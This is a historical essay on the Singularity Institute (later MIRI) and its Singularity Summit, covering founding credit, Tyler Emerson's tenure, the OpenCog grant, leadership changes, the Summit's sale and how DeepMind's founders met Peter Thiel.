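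Brooks, the keynote speaker, was calmer. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, recounted Brooks's argument that building a powerful AI by accident is about as plausible as accidentally building a 747 in your back yard. Brooks expected gradual change instead of a sudden event, and thought people would have altered themselves and their world by the time such an AI arrived. He compared forecasters to the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons and could not have predicted aircraft noise. The 747 argument is a good argument against AI that emerges by itself, but Omohundro was talking about systems that people would build on purpose.

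### Who founded it?

Emerson gave two accounts of the summit's origins. In spring 2006, when the blogger at Fight Aging! called the institute the event's "principal driving force", Emerson replied that this was only partially accurate. He described it as a Stanford event that the Symbolic Systems Program organised and the institute co-sponsored. In the August 2007 release, he said he had "created the summit" because too few people understood the issues around advanced AI.

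These statements conflict less than they seem to. Stanford was formally the host in 2006, and Emerson would have risked the university's goodwill by telling bloggers that the event was really his. By 2007 the institute was running the Summit without Stanford, so he no longer had that reason to be modest.

Later accounts differ on who founded the Summit. The 2008 release credits Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel. MIRI credits itself, Kurzweil and Thiel, and mentions Emerson only as one of the people who introduced the 2006 and 2007 events. Reinhart also credited MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel in 2011. Some online accounts credit Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel.

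The best evidence that Emerson led the first Summit comes from Kurzweil's publicist, who had every reason to give Kurzweil the main credit but wrote at the time that Emerson "led this effort in conjunction with Kurzweil" and had pulled it off without a glitch. Emerson was also a press contact for all three events, a moderator in 2006, chair in 2007 and "curator" in 2008. Modha (2008), who spoke at the San Jose Summit, subsequently named him first in *Singularity Summit 2008* among the people who had organised and run it, ahead of Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein, Jonas Lamis and Gyale Young. Emerson had gained relevant experience from working on the 2003 Stanford conference.

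Kurzweil was the first Summit's most famous speaker, and his website was a co-sponsor. Thiel moderated, and Abate called him "a principal backer" of the 2007 event. It is less certain that Thiel was involved from the start. In spring 2006, Emerson told Fight Aging! that the co-sponsors were the institute, Kurzweil's website and the student group. Thiel's hedge fund appeared only in the release of 13 April. But Thiel's matching challenge had just raised money for the Summit, so the omission may mean little.

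There is little evidence that Yudkowsky helped found the Summit. He spoke at the first two and passed on the press release, and the institute existed in large part because of his ideas, but no document from these years shows him organising the event.

The 2008 list is therefore the best of the three, even though Emerson was the contact on that release and may well have written it. MIRI's version is consistent with it, since Emerson worked for the institute, but doesn't show who did the work. All the lists omit Davies, whose programme hosted the first Summit and who opened it with Emerson and Thiel.

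## Building a staff and handing over

Three of the people whom Modha named alongside Emerson as organisers of the 2008 Summit also held titles at the institute: Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein and Jonas Lamis. They appear in the *Master Document*, the internal draft of 9 January 2008 that contained that year's budget. Emerson's first bulletin had listed three staff, and the draft lists nine:

| Area | Staff |
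|---|---|
| Research | Ben Goertzel (director), Eliezer Yudkowsky (fellow) |
| Open-source software | David Hart |
| Outreach | Bruce Klein |
| Partnerships | Jonas Lamis |
| Strategy | Colby Thomson |
| Venture development | Pejman Makhfi |
| Administration | Susan Fonseca-Klein |
| Overall management | Tyler Emerson |

Only Goertzel, Hart and Yudkowsky had titles to do with research or software. The nine can't all have been full-time employees on professional salaries, because nine people on Yudkowsky's 2009 salary of $88,200 would have cost about $794,000, twice the whole draft budget. Michael Anissimov, the advocacy director from 2004, is missing from the draft, which suggests that he had left before the institute hired him as media director in early 2009. Timelines leaves open whether he had.

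The five directors were Emerson, Kurzweil, Michael Raimondi, and Brian and Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky, the third founder, was not on the board. Kurzweil's seat tied the institute more closely to the looser idea of the singularity, which Yudkowsky had carefully separated from his own in his 2007 talk.

There were also eight advisors: Thiel, Bostrom, Omohundro, Peter Cheeseman of NASA, the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, Neil Jacobstein of the software company Teknowledge, Barney Pell of the search company Powerset, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Nanotech Institute. According to MIRI's list of talks, all of them except Cheeseman and de Grey had already appeared at a Summit.

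The draft is good evidence of who held which title, but it contains almost nothing about what the institute was for. Only the word "Text" appears under "Mission", "Goals" and "Guiding Principles". Whoever later posted it online described it as "practically from a non-existent version of SIAI".

### Goertzel and OpenCog

The draft lists research fellowships and OpenCog as the two core research projects. OpenCog was an attempt to build AGI as open-source software. Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran the software company Novamente, became the institute's director of research in 2007 and led OpenCog.

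According to Timelines, OpenCog began in 2008 with a grant from the institute and a large body of code and designs donated by Novamente, which had been developing them since 2001. Google's Summer of Code, which pays people to write open-source software, funded eleven interns to work on it that summer. Goertzel's work at the institute was limited to OpenCog, so despite his title he apparently did not direct Yudkowsky's research.

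The size of the grant is unknown. The draft budget set aside $188,000 for research. Yudkowsky's salary would have taken nearly half, leaving about $100,000 for OpenCog and everything else.

The grant is hard to reconcile with what the institute had told its supporters. Its policy since 2004, which Emerson had defended to Werking in 2006, was to settle the theory of Friendliness before building anything. Two years after that exchange, the institute was funding AGI software without having announced that the theory was ready.

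As written, the 2004 policy covered only projects with a major potential for existential risk, and the institute could have argued that OpenCog was nowhere near dangerous. But nobody can withdraw open-source code once it is released, and OpenCog's purpose was to reach AGI. Goertzel hoped to do so quickly. His talk at the 2007 Summit was called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try".

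Goertzel set out his disagreement with the institute in an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The scary idea was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it Friendly would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel accepted that this could happen, but he thought the institute had never given a rigorous argument that it was likely.

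He considered the argument that most possible minds would not care about people. He answered that developers would design an AGI and teach it, making it much more likely than a random mind to have values like ours. He also doubted that theory alone could show how to make an AGI ethical. He wanted to build early, limited systems, study how they behaved, and work out the theory from the results, as other sciences do.

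Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director in 2011, argued the opposite. "We can't try an intelligence explosion and see how it turns out," he said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. In his view, people would have to make the right predictions before they could run any experiments.

The main question is whether a weak AGI is a good guide to a strong one. Goertzel's method would catch any fault that appears while people can still switch the system off and repair it, but not one that appears only once the system is too capable for anyone to correct, which is the case the institute worried about most. However, a theory that nobody can test on a working system may describe the wrong kind of machine.

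Goertzel published his reasons two years after the grant, so they may not be the ones he gave at the time. It is also unclear who proposed the grant, or whether Yudkowsky objected to it.

### Emerson leaves

Emerson left in early 2009, after nearly five years in the job. On 16 February, Michael Vassar introduced himself as president in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009) and wrote that he had been taking over the management "over the last few weeks". He mentioned Emerson once, to tell volunteers, donors and researchers that they should now get in touch with him "rather than with Tyler Emerson". He gave no reason for the change, and none has come to light elsewhere. No record of Emerson's later professional work has come to light either.

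Vassar had a business degree and came from an online music licensing company he had founded. He had supported the institute since its early days, and said he had played "a major role in arranging matching funds" for the 2007 challenge. If so, Emerson shares the credit for that drive with Vassar, who was a volunteer at the time.

Vassar counted the Summit among the institute's successes and planned to build on it, but he wrote mostly about research. He praised two chapters Yudkowsky had written for an Oxford book on global catastrophic risks. He described a project to find out what experts thought about the timing and risks of advanced AI, and a software tool that would show people where their forecasts about future technology contradicted one another. The institute released the tool that December as The Uncertain Future. He did not mention OpenCog or Goertzel, who was still director of research.

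The omission in the introductory letter foreshadowed Goertzel stepping down in 2010. Timelines, citing his blog post, says he did so after Emerson left and the institute lost interest in OpenCog.

The institute also rewrote the mission on its tax return that year. From 2007 to 2009, the mission had begun "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". From 2010, it was to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI. The stated mission had moved from building AI towards theory.

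In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, asked the institute's staff in an interview why they had no patents or commercial products. They replied that spreading knowledge generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous and work directly against their mission. Their reply made the institute's change of position explicit, since three years earlier it had helped pay for an AGI project whose code anyone could download.

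Karnofsky was sceptical. He thought a group with real insight into AGI should be able to produce something useful in a harmless area, such as speech recognition or translation, which would bring in money and show outsiders that the group was competent. The test was fair, but translation was an unlucky example of a harmless area, because research on machine translation produced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017.

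The main new activity was a visiting fellows programme, which began in 2009 and brought people to live and work with the staff for a few months. Many of the fellows had discovered the institute through LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. When Karnofsky asked about the programme, it cost about $15,000 a month, more than a third of the institute's spending. Fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. They were working on models of friendliness and on what the apparent absence of aliens implies about humanity's chances of settling the stars. The staff said the programme had almost paid for itself in donations. It had a small precedent under Emerson, when the institute started taking summer interns in 2008.

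Karnofsky had asked the staff to describe everything the institute was doing. In their answer, they named only one of the nine people in the January 2008 draft, Yudkowsky. The notes are not a full staff list, since they also omit Anissimov, who stayed until 2013. Still, very little of Emerson's team seems to have remained two years after he left.

### From Muehlhauser to Bourgon

Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He said that as an intern he had spent more than a hundred hours working with everyone in the organisation to write its first strategic plan, which the board then ratified. The institute was 11 years old by then. Its first bulletin had listed planning among Emerson's priorities, but the half-empty draft of January 2008 may be as far as he got with a written plan. Vassar had not produced one either.

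Vassar had offered to give up his salary to start a personalised medicine company. He kept the title of president until he left in 2012. According to Timelines, Muehlhauser later got much of the credit for making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors. He also wanted the institute to focus on AI, and planned to move most of its work on human rationality into a separate organisation, which became the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012.

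Nate Soares replaced Muehlhauser in June 2015. He was working at Google when he attended his first workshop at the institute in 2013. In April 2023 Malo Bourgon became chief executive, Soares became president and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Bourgon and Soares still hold those posts in late 2026.

MIRI's first mission was to create a self-improving AI. It now opposes anyone building one with current methods, and its main aim is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. In April 2024 it started a team to work on the technical side of regulation. Two months later its agent foundations researchers, who had worked on the mathematics of aligning AI, left to continue independently. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in a 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

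### The Summit after Emerson

The 2009 Summit took place in New York on 3 and 4 October. According to Myers's Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* (2009), more than 800 people came, and a weekend ticket cost $498, about ten times what Emerson had charged in 2007. At that price, 204 tickets would have covered the institute's reported spending on the 2007 event. The staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that the Summit was slightly profitable.

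The New York Summit drew about as many people as the 2007 Summit had at its low price. But the New York audience was new, and three years of press coverage had made the event better known. Emerson might well have had trouble selling $498 tickets in 2007.

The New York speakers included the philosopher David Chalmers and two AI theorists, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Goertzel spoke there and again in 2010, so the institute had not shut him out. Many computer scientists still ignored the subject. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley who did not attend, told Myers that none of their colleagues had ever mentioned the singularity.

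Karnofsky noticed that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. Hanson had complained that the event borrowed credibility from its speakers, but their appearances did not make the institute more credible to Karnofsky.

The Summit took place in San Francisco in August 2010 and in New York again in October 2011. The October 2012 programme included Steven Pinker on the history of violence, the animal scientist Temple Grandin on different ways of thinking, and a question-and-answer session with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. There were still talks on AI, but much of the weekend covered other subjects.

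On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit. The institute also sold its own name and web domain, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Joshua Fox, who followed the institute's work, welcomed the sale because the Summit "was always off-topic" for the institute. Consistent with that view, Muehlhauser published a new strategy in April 2013 for less public outreach and more mathematical research on Friendly AI.

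Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its old form, so the 2012 event was in effect the last. According to Timelines, some of the Summit's character passed to EA Global, the conference of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Amy Willey Labenz, the Summit's executive producer from 2010 to 2012, later organised EA Global in some years.

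### How DeepMind met Thiel

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 Summit. Hassabis talked about combining neuroscience with machine learning to reach AGI, and Legg talked about how to measure intelligence. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor.

The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography for which he interviewed Hassabis at length. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis went to the conference, which Mallaby placed "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo", because he had heard that California had real venture capitalists. Hassabis met Thiel there and, instead of describing his company, talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess. Thiel, a strong player, invited him to his house the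 next day. Hassabis pitched his company there and came away with about $2 million. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million.

Other versions differ in the details. *Book Review*, by the blogger millicosm, tells the story from Mallaby's book with two more steps, in which Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relies on the New York Times, sets the chess conversation at a party in Thiel's home. Thiel had given a party at home for the 2007 Summit, so if he did the same in 2010, the versions may differ only about where the two men talked. Every version of the chess story probably goes back to Hassabis, but the Summit programme independently confirms that he and Legg were there.

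It is hard to tell whether Hassabis and Legg needed the Summit to reach Thiel. Legg had won an academic prize from the institute's Canadian branch by February 2009, when Vassar praised his work, and he evidently knew Yudkowsky well enough to make introductions. He could have asked for a meeting with Thiel without a conference. But Mallaby said that Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else would fund an AI start-up so far from a product. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started later or not at all.

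Emerson had left about a year and a half earlier, and none of these accounts mentions him. He contributed indirectly, by running the conference through its first three years and helping to keep Thiel involved with the institute.
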